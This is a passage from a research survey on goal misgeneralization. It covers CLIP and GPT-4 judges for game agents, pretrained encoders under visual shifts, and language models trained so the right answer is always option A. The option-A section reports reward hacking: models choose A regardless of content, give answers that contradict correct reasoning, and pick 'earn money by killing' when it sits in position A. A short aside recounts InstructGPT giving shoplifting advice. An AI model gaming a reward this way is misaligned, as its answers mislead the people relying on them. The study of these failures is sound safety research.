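The blue-gem test gives the best reason to think that the fine-tuned CLIP had not become a wall detector. CLIP's fine-tuning data contained coins but no gems. ARP scored 77.05% with the frozen CLIP and 79.06% with the fine-tuned one, compared with InstructRL's 63.99%. A policy guided by a wall detector should have run to the end and scored about the same as InstructRL. The result suggests that CLIP kept its general knowledge of gems, or at least of conspicuous objects, after fine-tuning, and that this knowledge influenced the policy.

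ARP's results in the maze with three objects are less encouraging. It scored 33.33% with the frozen CLIP and 38.38% with the fine-tuned one. Adjusted for the expert's own failures, as with InstructRL, these scores correspond to real success rates of about 22% and 25%. Both are higher than InstructRL's rate but lower than the rate expected from choosing an object at random.

CLIP may be less useful in mazes. CoinRun's view scrolls, so the coin appears on screen only when the agent is fairly near it, and a model that recognises coins can detect that change. A maze image shows the target from the start, so the score can track progress only by reflecting the distance between two small objects, which captions don't often describe.

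Kim and colleagues also built a version of ARP that measures progress with a picture of the goal instead of a sentence. At each step, CLIP compares the current image with the goal image. This version beat the InstructRL variant with goal images on all three tests, probably because it received a running measure of how closely the current view resembled the picture. It did about as well as ARP with an ordinary sentence. ARP's return-prediction task could explain some of its advantage over InstructRL, but the result suggests that the form in which an agent receives information about the goal can matter as much as the information itself.

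### A language model that compares runs

In their 2024 maze study, *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Houda Nait El Barj and Théophile Sautory used the language model GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and only during training. Their agent had the same convolutional design as Langosco and colleagues' maze agent and no pretrained parts. They trained it with PPO for 50 million steps on the game's own reward, in mazes where the cheese was in a square region at the top right. They then paused training and gave 300 of the agent's runs to GPT-4.

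GPT-4 received each maze as a grid of numbers, in which 1 marked a wall, 0 a path, 2 the mouse's starting point and 10 the cheese. The researchers explained in the prompt that the mouse was supposed to get the cheese and asked how this goal might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location could not be told apart. It also named other possible problems, such as changing walls and fake cheeses, which the researchers set aside.

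They then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and collected 158 runs, cutting each to at most 50 steps. The agent reached the cheese in 46% of them. They formed 1,800 pairs of runs from mazes of the same size and asked GPT-4 which run in each pair was preferable. GPT-4 chose the second option 56% of the time and the first 43%, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

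A small convolutional network, the *reward model*, learned to reproduce these preferences. It assigns a reward $\hat R$ to every move, and the probability that it prefers run $\omega^1$ to run $\omega^2$ is

$$P(\omega^1\succ\omega^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_{\omega^1}\hat R}{\exp\sum_{\omega^1}\hat R+\exp\sum_{\omega^2}\hat R}$$

If one run's rewards total 2 and the other's total 1, the model assigns a 73% probability to the first being preferred. On 388 held-out pairs, about 96% of the model's clear preferences matched GPT-4's. But the model reproduced only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences and treated many of the others as ties.

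For the last 25 million steps, the agent returned to its original mazes, with the cheese near the corner. Its reward was now

$$R'=\lambda\hat R+(1-\lambda)R$$

where *R* is the game's reward. In the main version, λ = 1, so the learned reward replaced the original completely. A comparison agent trained with the game's reward for all 75 million steps.

The agent trained with GPT-4's feedback earned the maximum reward in training for every region size. In mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, it did better than the comparison agent for training regions of size 2 to 7 and 9, with the largest gain at size 4, but no better for size 1. An equal mix of the two rewards (λ = 0.5) brought no gain for regions smaller than 4, apparently because the game's reward outweighed the learned model's rare and mild penalties.

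The failure at size 1 was unavoidable because both goals lead to the same moves there. With a larger region, the two goals sometimes require different moves, and the learned reward can favor the right ones much more strongly than the game does, since the game barely penalizes a detour. Nait El Barj and Sautory say that the learned reward penalizes an agent for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. For the largest regions, the comparison agent already learned to find the cheese, which left less to improve.

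The test rewards appear only in a chart, with no mention of repeated runs. Since identically trained maze agents can differ a lot, an improvement at any one region size could be luck. But rewards improved at seven sizes and declined at none, which is harder to attribute to luck. If the feedback had no effect and each of the seven differences were equally likely to go either way, all seven would be improvements less than 1% of the time.

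It is harder to say how much GPT-4 contributed. When asked whether a given path reached the cheese, it was right 77% of the time, where guessing would score about 50%. It could solve only 10% of mazes itself, and all of those needed three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as a promising sign that a model can supervise a task it can't perform. But a few lines of code could have checked without error whether each run ended at the cheese, and those labels might have trained a better reward model. The researchers could also have continued training in the new mazes with the game's own reward, but they deliberately ruled that out to imitate a situation in which the designers can't obtain the reward or change the training environment.

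### Where the extra information came from

The two methods add information at different times. In ARP, CLIP keeps scoring images during the test, including those with displaced coins, so the gain comes from the policy and CLIP together and doesn't show that the policy has learned to pursue the coin without CLIP's help. The policy may have learned something closer to keeping CLIP's scores at the expected level, which would take it to the coin only as long as those scores lead there.

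In the maze study, GPT-4 is used only before the test, so if the finished agent reaches the cheese more often, its own policy has changed. That change comes from a new reward built from GPT-4's feedback on runs in which the cheese and the corner were apart, and GPT-4 had been told in the prompt which of the two mattered. A person who knew the goal could have given the same feedback, and GPT-4 never worked with the game's images, so the study doesn't test whether pretrained visual concepts favour the intended goal.

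In Kim and colleagues' main comparison, InstructRL did worse than ARP on all three tests. Both methods use the same pretrained image encoder and the same recordings, which suggests that ARP did better because of its additional signal.

### Later work on pretrained judges

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a pretrained judge in CoinRun or in these mazes. CLIP has had mixed results as a judge elsewhere. Lindner and colleagues used it to train a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, with a single sentence for each task and no demonstrations. Only the largest CLIP model they tried worked for kneeling, and the humanoid never properly learned to stand on one leg. With smaller models, it appeared to exploit errors in the score. ARP uses one of the smaller CLIP models, so a larger one might do better in the games.

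*ARM-FM* (2025) reports that a CLIP reward produced no progress on any of three MiniGrid tasks, which are simple grid-world puzzles involving keys and doors. *Subgoals as Compass* (2026) got better results on MiniGrid by giving CLIP a few labelled examples of each subgoal and having it recognise them in order. Designers have also moved to larger vision-language models, and *VLM-AR3L* (2026) includes CLIP similarity only as a baseline. However, *GoalLadder* (2025) notes that rewards learned from these larger models' preferences are still noisy. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tested five progress models on robot tasks and found large errors in all of them unless they were told which step the robot was on. When a task required eight button presses, a model could return nearly the same value for every press. CoinRun and the mazes avoid this problem because each has only one thing to reach.

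The newer studies that do use related mazes change the training itself. Brown and Young vary the sequence of goals, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varies the levels. One experiment in the minimax regret paper resembles the 2024 maze study, but a small share of its training levels place the cheese somewhere in a square region around the usual corner. Agents trained the ordinary way earned little reward when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, whatever the size of the region. Methods that seek out high-regret levels sometimes succeeded. These methods used the game's own reward and no pretrained model, so gains like those from GPT-4's feedback may not require a language model.

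## Language models trained where the right answer is always option A

In the experiments so far, a pretrained model encoded images or judged progress for an agent that still had to learn the game. A language model can be the whole agent, and it may be able to do the task before any reward training. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin may never have learned to recognise it. But if a language model can already solve the problems and still learns to always choose option A, a lack of ability can't be the reason.

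### An early example: "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues tried a simple version of this in 2022 with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (adjustable weights), without training it further. Their prompt described a computer system that evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3, asks for the value of any unknown variable, and gives the answer once it has every value. The prompt then gave ten worked dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. They tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

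When an expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the right variables, so it had learned more than to ask two questions. But it also asked a question when there were no unknowns. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and, after the user replied with 6, answered 8. The ten dialogues were equally consistent with two goals, asking for whatever is unknown or asking at least one question before answering. Gopher's behaviour matched the second goal, even though the opening description favoured the first.

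InstructRL also received an English sentence that indicated the intended goal, but its training gave it little incentive to connect the words with the game. Gopher was trained on a huge amount of text and could do the sum, but it still asked the needless question.

Shah and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on shoplifting, perhaps because it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. They list it only as a possible case of goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have favoured the advice.

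### Moving the right answer instead of the coin

The closest language counterpart of the displaced-coin test is in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026). They started with GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, and had the language model GPT-4.1-mini write three wrong answers for each problem, based on common mistakes. This gave them 1,266 multiple-choice training questions.

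In the biased version of the training set, the right answer is always option A. The control version has the same questions and answers, but the right answer is shuffled among A, B, C and D. The test uses 135 new questions, with the right answer also shuffled. The intended goal is to choose the right answer, and the proxy goal is to choose A. As in CoinRun, the reward is correct on every training example.

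A model that always chooses A still gets about 25% of the test questions right by luck, just as a CoinRun agent that is indifferent to coins still collects some by accident. This effect is much easier to account for here. In CoinRun, researchers had to run a separate experiment to learn that an indifferent agent would collect more than half of the coins.

Mishra and colleagues trained ten models from the Qwen2.5 (Alibaba), Llama 3 (Meta) and Gemma 3 (Google) families. The models have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026, and all had already been trained to follow instructions. The researchers planned to train each one with three random seeds. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The original weights therefore still contain whatever the model knew about arithmetic, although the added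 matrices can override it.

The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of this kind of training, give the formula. If the rewards in a group have average *m* and standard deviation *s*, an answer *i* that earns reward *r*<sub>i</sub> has the *advantage*

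$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest.

Suppose a model answers a biased question eight times and chooses A six times. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each A has an advantage of about 0.58 and each of the other two answers has an advantage of about −1.73. An A reached by careful arithmetic gets the same credit as a guessed A. If all eight answers are A, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

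The model also earns a reward for using the required format, but not for reasoning soundly or for choosing the option its reasoning supports.

The order of the three training stages may matter a great deal. The model first gave only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter, the format used in the test. In the first two stages, it had to choose before writing out any reasoning. A small model can't reliably solve a multi-step problem that way, and choosing A was by far the easiest way to earn the reward. By the final stage, some models may have been choosing A almost every time, which would leave GRPO with little to learn from. Mishra and colleagues don't report a run that used the final format from the start, so it is unclear how many models would have learned the proxy if they had always been able to reason first.

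### Which models switched to A

After control training, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% of the test questions right and chose A 33% of the time. After biased training, it got about 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B went from 82% to 31% accuracy, and its rate of choosing A rose from 26% to 94%. With 135 questions, the sampling error is about four percentage points for an accuracy near 70%, so sampling error can't explain drops this large.

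Llama gave an answer other than A on only 6% of questions. Judging by Qwen2.5-1.5B, always choosing A would have scored between about 25% and 27%, so at least four of Llama's 31 points must have come from that 6%. Llama was therefore right at least two-thirds of the time when it didn't choose A. It seems to have kept solving the problems to some extent, occasionally answering with its solution rather than defaulting to A.

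The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept high accuracy and seldom fell back on A, although they had the same questions and reward. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama 3.1-8B is slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B. The strength and timing of the switch to A also varied between seeds.

A model that is already good at the task has less to gain from the proxy. If it solves a share *p* of the problems, it gets an average reward of *p* in biased training by solving them and 1 by always choosing A, so switching gains 1 − *p*. For Llama 3.1-8B, the gain is only 0.18 if the model can write out its reasoning. The gain would have been larger in the early stages, when the letter came first. Perhaps the larger Qwen models were better at solving the problems without written steps, but the paper doesn't give their accuracy in that format.

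How easily a model finds the proxy by chance probably explains less. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied training with checkers that mistakenly reward a particular behaviour. The damage depended mainly on how often the model showed that behaviour at the start and how well the behaviour matched the true reward. A model that spreads its answers evenly chooses A on a quarter of questions, so all ten models should have had plenty of chances to learn that choosing A was rewarded.

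The contrast between Qwen and Llama might also have little to do with goals. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker gave the wrong reward on a random 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% without the errors, whereas Llama 3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong. Random errors offer no proxy to learn, so Llama 3.1-8B may just be less stable in this kind of training. Its switch to A is therefore poor evidence that its pretraining favoured the wrong goal.

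### Right reasoning, wrong letter

In one test question, the first of three juice boxes costs $4, the second costs $5 more than the first, and the third costs $7 more than the first. The model has to find how much more the third costs than the second. After biased training, Qwen2.5-3B worked out prices of $9 and $11 and a difference of $2, which was option D, but it chose option A, which was 3.

When the reasoning reaches the right answer but the model selects a wrong option, Mishra and colleagues call it *reasoning-answer decoupling*. They describe the juice-box reasoning as explicitly rejecting A, which isn't quite right, because it stops at the number and never mentions the options. It leaves out the step of matching that number to a letter, which biased training never required.

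They counted such cases in two ways. A simple program checked whether the last number in the reasoning was correct, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the reasoning supported a verified solution. The table gives the share of all test questions on which each method found correct reasoning but a wrong choice.

| Model | Number check, control | Number check, biased | Judge, control | Judge, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
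| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.5% | 4.9% | 21.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 3.0% | 2.7% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 2.2% | 6.2% | 9.3% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3-1B | 5.7% | 9.9% | 31.1% | 26.9% |
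| Gemma 3-4B | 1.2% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 8.9% |

Among the Qwen models, the effect is largest for the mid-sized ones. The smallest model probably solves too few problems for its answers to contradict correct reasoning often. The largest usually chose the right option, which left few wrong choices to count.

The two methods give very different results. For Qwen2.5-3B, one finds decoupling on 19% of questions and the other on 66%. The judge probably overcounts. It found decoupling on 31% of questions for Gemma 3-1B after *control* training, which did nothing to encourage the model to ignore its reasoning, and on slightly fewer after biased training. Gupta and Joshi report similar leniency elsewhere, in a language model that accepted about a third of the wrong maths answers it checked. A rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers but rejected about a tenth of the right ones. The true decoupling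 rates probably lie between the two methods' counts.

The figures for Qwen2.5-3B, which has the most dramatic result, also have a problem. The paper lists the same spread across seeds, 0.020, for nearly every entry in this model's row, including one where the average is 0.000. Rates can't be negative, so an average of zero can't have a spread that large. Elsewhere the paper gives this model's results for only one seed, and the 66% may come from that seed alone. The rise in Qwen2.5-1.5B is better supported, because it appears with both methods and is much larger than the spread across seeds.

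Adding a model's accuracy to its decoupling rate gives an upper limit on the share of questions it reasoned through correctly, which allows a rough check on whether its reasoning got worse. By the judge's count, this total fell from 78% to 69% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so it kept most of its ability to solve the problems. For Llama 3.1-8B, the total fell from 84% to 60%. Llama's drop in accuracy therefore seems to come partly from worse reasoning, as well as from giving answers that don't match correct reasoning. This is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on the reasoning.

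A model's reasoning can also shift to support the proxy. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always A. The models then wrote reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern. A check for decoupling would miss such cases because the reasoning and the choice agree.

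In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning off at each point and forcing the model to answer early. If the model is already just as likely to give its final answer after a few words, the rest of the reasoning made no difference. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with rewards for correct answers, and the influence of the reasoning declined on 19 of them. On 18 tasks it ended up close to zero, so the model had in effect settled on its answer before it started to reason. No option was always right in these tasks, so ordinary reward training can reduce the effect of reasoning on the answer even when there is no proxy to learn.

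Running the same test on the option-A models would show whether they settle on A before reasoning, as the juice-box example suggests. Whatever the result, correct reasoning is good evidence that a model *can* work out the answer, even if it is weak evidence of how the model picks a letter. The reasoning is only partly independent of the choice, because the same network produces both and biased training can damage both. The CoinRun scores provide no comparable evidence, because when InstructRL missed a coin, the score did not show whether its encoder had registered the coin.

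Shah and colleagues require that the model be capable of the intended goal. Qwen2.5-1.5B also meets this requirement on many of the questions it gets wrong, at least if being able to calculate the answer is enough.

### Other questions, and an attempt to undo the training

The models also chose A more often on questions unlike those in training. Mishra and colleagues gave them 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, covering biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72–80% of them after biased training, compared with 24–32% after control training. One run of Qwen2.5-3B went from 34% to 82%, and one of Llama 3.2-3B reached 74%. With only 50 questions, a single run has a margin of error of about 12 points, but the increases were much larger.

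The researchers also asked the models to help choose a career. Option A was to earn money by killing people, and option B was to earn it through honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts after biased training, up from 4% before. When they swapped the two options, it never chose killing. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, the swap shows that the model was following the option's position rather than a preference for killing. Qwen2.5-3B's rate rose from 4% to 26%, and most of the larger models stayed near zero. Because this is a single question with an obvious answer, it shows that biased training can make a susceptible model choose even a clearly wrong option, but not how common such failures are.

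The researchers then trained the biased models for another 200 steps on shuffled questions. By the judge's count, the decoupling rate fell from 66% to under 1% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 29% to 11% for Llama 3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell only from 43% to 25%, with large differences between seeds. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, and the model still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A. Two runs of Llama 3.2-3B also still chose A on more than 70% of the MMLU questions. A researcher who looked only at maths accuracy could easily think that a model had recovered when it hadn't.

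GRPO may explain some of the unevenness. A model that always chooses A gives the same answer on every attempt at a shuffled question, so all its attempts earn the same reward for correctness and their advantages are zero. It can start to unlearn the habit only when it samples another letter. If it chooses A 99% of the time and makes eight attempts at each question, about 92% of questions will produce eight A's and give no training signal about which letter to choose. A model that chooses A 90% of the time would produce a useful mix of answers on more than half of the questions. Small differences in how completely the models had switched could therefore become large differences in how fast they recovered. The eight attempts are assumed for illustration, and Mishra and colleagues don't test this explanation.

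Qwen2.5-3B's quick recovery is also evidence that it could still do the intended task after biased training. Shah and colleagues provisionally treat a model as capable of a task if a little extra tuning is enough to get it to do the task, and Qwen2.5-3B needed only 200 steps.

### What pretraining contributed

Every model in the option-A experiment was pretrained, so the results can't show whether pretraining made the proxy more or less likely. A network with random weights wouldn't be a useful control because it couldn't read the questions. It could earn a reliable reward only by choosing A, so its failure on the test would be a capability failure. A better comparison would start from copies of one model saved at different points in its pretraining, all of them able to solve at least some of the problems. The nearest available substitute is to compare model sizes within a family. The larger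 Qwen models did better, but they differ from the smaller ones in more than how much they learned from pretraining.

Qwen2.5-1.5B could solve most of the problems but still learned to choose A. This rules out the most optimistic view, that a model with the right concepts and skills will learn the intended goal by itself.

Pretraining may also supply some of the mechanisms for following proxies. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied how language models often abandon a correct answer to follow a cue, which is text in the prompt that points to one option without giving real evidence for it. Most of the models tested already did this in plain text before any training as assistants. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with cues, was enough to bring out the behaviour in chat format. An option's position is a different kind of signal from a written cue, so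 this supports only the general point that pretrained models already have tendencies, some of them unhelpful.

"Choose A" may also not count as a goal. The CoinRun agent has to dodge saws and enemies to reach the wall, and this competence makes its behaviour look goal-directed, whereas always giving the same letter takes no skill. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization excludes behaviour that looks more like a device's than a goal-seeker's, and a model that always outputs A resembles a very simple device. Mishra and colleagues still call it goal misgeneralization. The reward is confounded in the same way in both cases, but the option-A model's behaviour may be closer to a bad habit than to the capable pursuit of a wrong goal.

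In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with a slightly more agent-like setup. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, sometimes over several turns, before answering. In each training run, they attached a meaningless tag to one kind of question. If the tag had appeared with factual questions, they added it to maths problems in the test to see whether the model would search the web unnecessarily.

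The model searched on 40% of GSM8K problems when they had a tag that looked like a label from a web index, and on 1% of the same problems without the tag. Before training, it almost never searched on these problems. The model is a version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had largely resisted choosing A, so resistance to one proxy doesn't carry over to every other proxy.

Tags that looked like computer code had almost no such effect when the researchers attached them to the maths problems and tested whether the model used Python needlessly. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model's maths improved little during training, whereas its accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%.

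They then attached the code-like tags to the factual questions. The model learned those questions as before, and the tags accompanied them just as reliably, but they raised needless searching by at most 3.5 percentage points, compared with up to 39 for tags that sounded like web search. Pretrained associations with the words seem to have made the proxy easier to learn here, though it is hard to be sure with only three tags of each kind.

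## Pretrained encoders on tests that do not separate two goals

Researchers have tested pretrained encoders in many other games and robot simulators, usually by changing how the scene looks and measuring the reward. Some of the gains are large, but none of these tests separates the intended goal from a proxy, so a higher reward does not show whether pretraining helped the agent learn the intended goal.

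Suppose two CoinRun agents play levels with an unfamiliar background but with the coin still at the right-hand end. An agent trained from scratch finishes 40% of the levels, and one with a pretrained encoder finishes 80%. The encoder helps the agent finish levels, but finishing a level means reaching both the coin and the wall, so the success rate rises from 40% to 80% for both goals.

Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, define this kind of test precisely: the training and test environments follow the same rules, and only the images differ. Let $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_{R'}(\pi)$ be the average test rewards of a policy π under the coin reward *R* and the right-hand-end reward *R′* from the first section. If the coin is always at the end, then

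$$J_R(\pi)=J_{R'}(\pi)$$

whatever the background looks like. A better encoder may produce a better policy, but that raises both sides by the same amount.

Most of the tests in this literature have no known proxy goal. They mainly measure whether an agent avoids capability failure when conditions change. Preventing capability failure could make a wrong goal easier to spot, because an agent has to play well before anyone can tell which goal it is pursuing.

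### Backgrounds, colours and textures

Yuan and colleagues' agent, PIE-G, uses ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They froze the classifier's weights and trained only the layers that turn its features into actions, though some of the classifier's running averages kept adapting to the images it received. The main tests used the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies learn to walk, run or spin an object.

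In the hardest test, fast-changing video replaced the plain background and the ground disappeared. Averaged over six tasks, PIE-G earned 55% more reward than SVEA, the strongest rival on all six. SVEA trains its encoder from scratch and uses altered training images to make it robust. PIE-G's gain ranged from 2% for swinging up a pole to 127% for spinning an object. With milder videos, SVEA was clearly better at the pole task.

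It is doubtful that PIE-G did well because it had a concept of what it was looking at. The early layers of an image classifier mostly detect edges and outlines, and the later ones represent the picture's contents more abstractly. When Yuan and colleagues changed the colours of the scene, a walking agent scored 884 with features from the second of four groups of layers, but only 306 with features from the last. If a pretrained network has anything like a concept of a coin, it is probably in the last layers, which were the least useful here. CLIP did about as well as the ImageNet classifier on some tasks and worse on others.

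Fine-tuning the encoder made the agents less robust to video backgrounds. The walking agent's score fell from 600 to 455, a running agent's from 150 to 122, and a standing agent's from 852 to 771. All the agents had trained on one plain background, so fine-tuning probably fitted the encoder to that background and weakened its more general features.

Pretrained encoders looked much worse in Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers studied model-based agents, which learn to predict how their environment will respond and use those predictions to plan or practise. They gave these agents eight kinds of frozen pretrained encoder, including CLIP and DINOv2 (a successor to DINO), and tested them on ten tasks. For most tasks, they trained the agents on about 80% of the possible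 colours and sizes and tested them on the rest. On average, agents with an encoder trained from scratch earned more reward than those with any of the pretrained encoders, in both training and testing.

One task was to put a red cube on a green one. Schneider and colleagues varied the cubes' sizes and colours but kept red and green as the cues for which cube went where. That keeps the task fair, but it means colour never conflicts with another cue in the test levels, unlike in the colour-shape maze.

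These changes may have been too mild for pretraining to matter, because the agents had already seen many colours in training. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore changed features that had stayed constant during training. They trained a robot arm to pick up objects from a light wooden table and tested it on a dark one, and they trained a car to drive in clear daylight and tested it in fog, in rain and at night. They used DreamerV3, one of the two algorithms in the 2024 study, with DINOv2 and CLIP encoders that were frozen, partly fine-tuned or fully fine-tuned.

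The table compares the agent trained from scratch with the pretrained agent that lost the least reward. Each figure is the drop in reward relative to familiar conditions.

| Change | Encoder from scratch | Pretrained encoder with the smallest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Darker table texture | 106% | 28% (DINOv2, partly fine-tuned) |
| Some cloud, rain or fog | 79% | 6% (DINOv2, frozen) |
| Heavy fog or rain at night | 87% | 33% (DINOv2, frozen) |

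A drop of more than 100% is possible because of how Jones and colleagues scale the reward. If an agent earns $G_a$, a random agent earns $G_r$ and the maximum is $G_m$, the score is

$$G_{\text{norm}}=\frac{G_a-G_r}{G_m-G_r}$$

A random agent scores 0, so an agent whose score fell from 0.50 to −0.03, a drop of 106%, would have done worse than one choosing its moves at random. On the dark table, the arm trained from scratch tended to turn its camera away. This is a capability failure, so what the pretrained encoders preserved was the ability to do the task.

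The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining either. The encoder trained from scratch was a convolutional network with 5 million parameters, while DINOv2 and CLIP were transformers with 21 million and 88 million parameters and received sharper images. Each encoder had only three training runs.

The fully fine-tuned arms also failed on the dark table and tended to look away. Jones and colleagues found that a fully fine-tuned CLIP spread its attention over the table, and they suspect it had learned to use the wood texture as a cue. That would be a small example of fine-tuning teaching a pretrained encoder to rely on a coincidence in the training data. Encoders that could still classify ImageNet pictures after fine-tuning generally coped better with the hardest changes. The correlations were 0.92 for driving and 0.86 for the arm, but they come from only a handful of encoders.

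### New objects and positions

Jones and colleagues also tested the arm on unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places. In training, objects appeared at random in a square about 18 centimetres wide. In the test, they appeared just outside it, in a ring about one centimetre wide. Reward fell by an average of 4.7%, and the agent trained from scratch did best. Like the displaced-coin test, this one moved the objects, but only a short distance. The objects had also moved around throughout training, so no fixed place could have served as a proxy for them.

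Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) compared pretrained encoders with one another in a much larger study, *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*. They trained 240 encoders and 11,520 policies for a simulated robot finger in a bowl with a cube. The encoders were variational autoencoders, which learn to compress an image into a few numbers, here ten, and rebuild the image from them. They were pretrained on images of the same finger, bowl and cube, not on the broad range of images used to train DINOv2 or CLIP.

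Träuble and colleagues froze the encoders and trained policies either to touch the cube or to push it to a given place. The encoders had seen cubes in eight colours, but the policies were trained with only four of them. The researchers then tested the policies with the other four colours, with colours that neither the encoders nor the policies had seen, and with a sphere instead of the cube.

The policies did surprisingly well when a sphere replaced the cube. If the sphere was in a familiar colour, every policy brought the finger to within five centimetres of it on average. Almost 70% of the policies still did so when the sphere was in a colour that even the encoder had never seen.

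The encoder's ability to locate the cube explained part of the difference between policies. Träuble and colleagues trained a small network to read facts about the scene, such as the cube's position, from the encoder's ten numbers, and measured its accuracy when the colours changed. Encoders that did well on this check, which takes little compute, tended to produce policies that still performed well under the same kind of change. The study had up to 20 policies per encoder, so this result depends much less on chance differences between random seeds than the results of most experiments above.

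However, the study has no agents trained from scratch, so it can't show how much pretraining helped. The bowl also contained only one object at a time, so a policy that had learned to touch cubes would have made the same moves as one that had learned to touch whatever was in the bowl. The researchers counted touching the sphere as a success. In the pushing task, the policy received the target position as numbers alongside the encoder's output. A better encoder could help the policy find the cube, but the policy never had to work out the target position from the image.

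### A language model as the agent's memory

*History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Paischer, Adler and colleagues, 2022) used a pretrained language model as an agent's memory. In the agent, HELM, a convolutional network trained from scratch processes the current image. A frozen language model with 257 million parameters, pretrained on Wikipedia text, summarizes the images so far for the policy.

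A language model expects words, so HELM turns each image into a blend of the model's representations of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If *o* is the image as a list of pixel values, *P* a fixed table of random numbers and *E* the table of token representations, the language model receives

$$x^{\top}=\operatorname{softmax}(\beta\, o^{\top}P^{\top}E^{\top})\,E$$

Multiplying by *P* scrambles the pixels into a list of numbers of the right length. The softmax then gives the most weight to the tokens that most resemble that list, and β controls how much more weight they get. Nothing in this procedure connects a picture of a key with the word "key". When the agent faced a closed door, for example, the closest token was "recollection".

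Paischer and colleagues compared HELM with an agent whose memory was trained from scratch and with one that had no memory. They used six Procgen games in a mode that rewards remembering, including the maze game but not CoinRun, and trained for 25 million steps. HELM did significantly better than the agent with a learned memory in four of the six games. It also did better in the maze game, but the difference was just short of statistically significant.

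The pretraining itself seems to have helped. In KeyCorridor, a Minigrid task where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, HELM learned less well when its language model started from random weights. But these experiments measured how quickly agents learned. In Procgen, the agents trained on the full range of levels, and no separate test moved the target or changed the background.

The researchers also trained an agent on blank images to measure how much reward it could earn without visual information. In the maze game, it earned 2.7 points out of a possible 10. In two other games, both agents without a language model did worse than the blank-image agent, possibly because the varied backgrounds misled them. A moderate reward is therefore weak evidence that an agent has detected its target.

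One of the HELM experiments was nearly a goal misgeneralization test. Paischer and colleagues generated mazes of random sizes and always put the goal tile in the lower right corner. The agent started in a random place and saw only a 9×9 area around itself. HELM's average reward was 0.185, compared with 0.16 for the agent without memory and 0.05 for the agent with a learned memory. The reward fits "go to the goal tile" and "go to the lower right corner" equally well, as in the corner maze with a 1×1 training region. The experiment had no mazes with the tile elsewhere, so HELM may just have been better at finding the corner.

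HELM's random scrambling also made some important images almost identical. In the Minigrid Memory task, the agent sees either a key or a ball in the first room and must later turn towards the matching object. After 2 million steps, HELM still did no better than picking a side at random. Later in 2022, Paischer, Adler and colleagues, in *Toward Semantic History Compression for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the scrambling with CLIP's frozen image encoder, and the resulting agent, HELMv2, solved the task. The cosine similarity between views with the key and views with the ball fell from 0.99 to 0.83, which made them much easier for the language model to distinguish.

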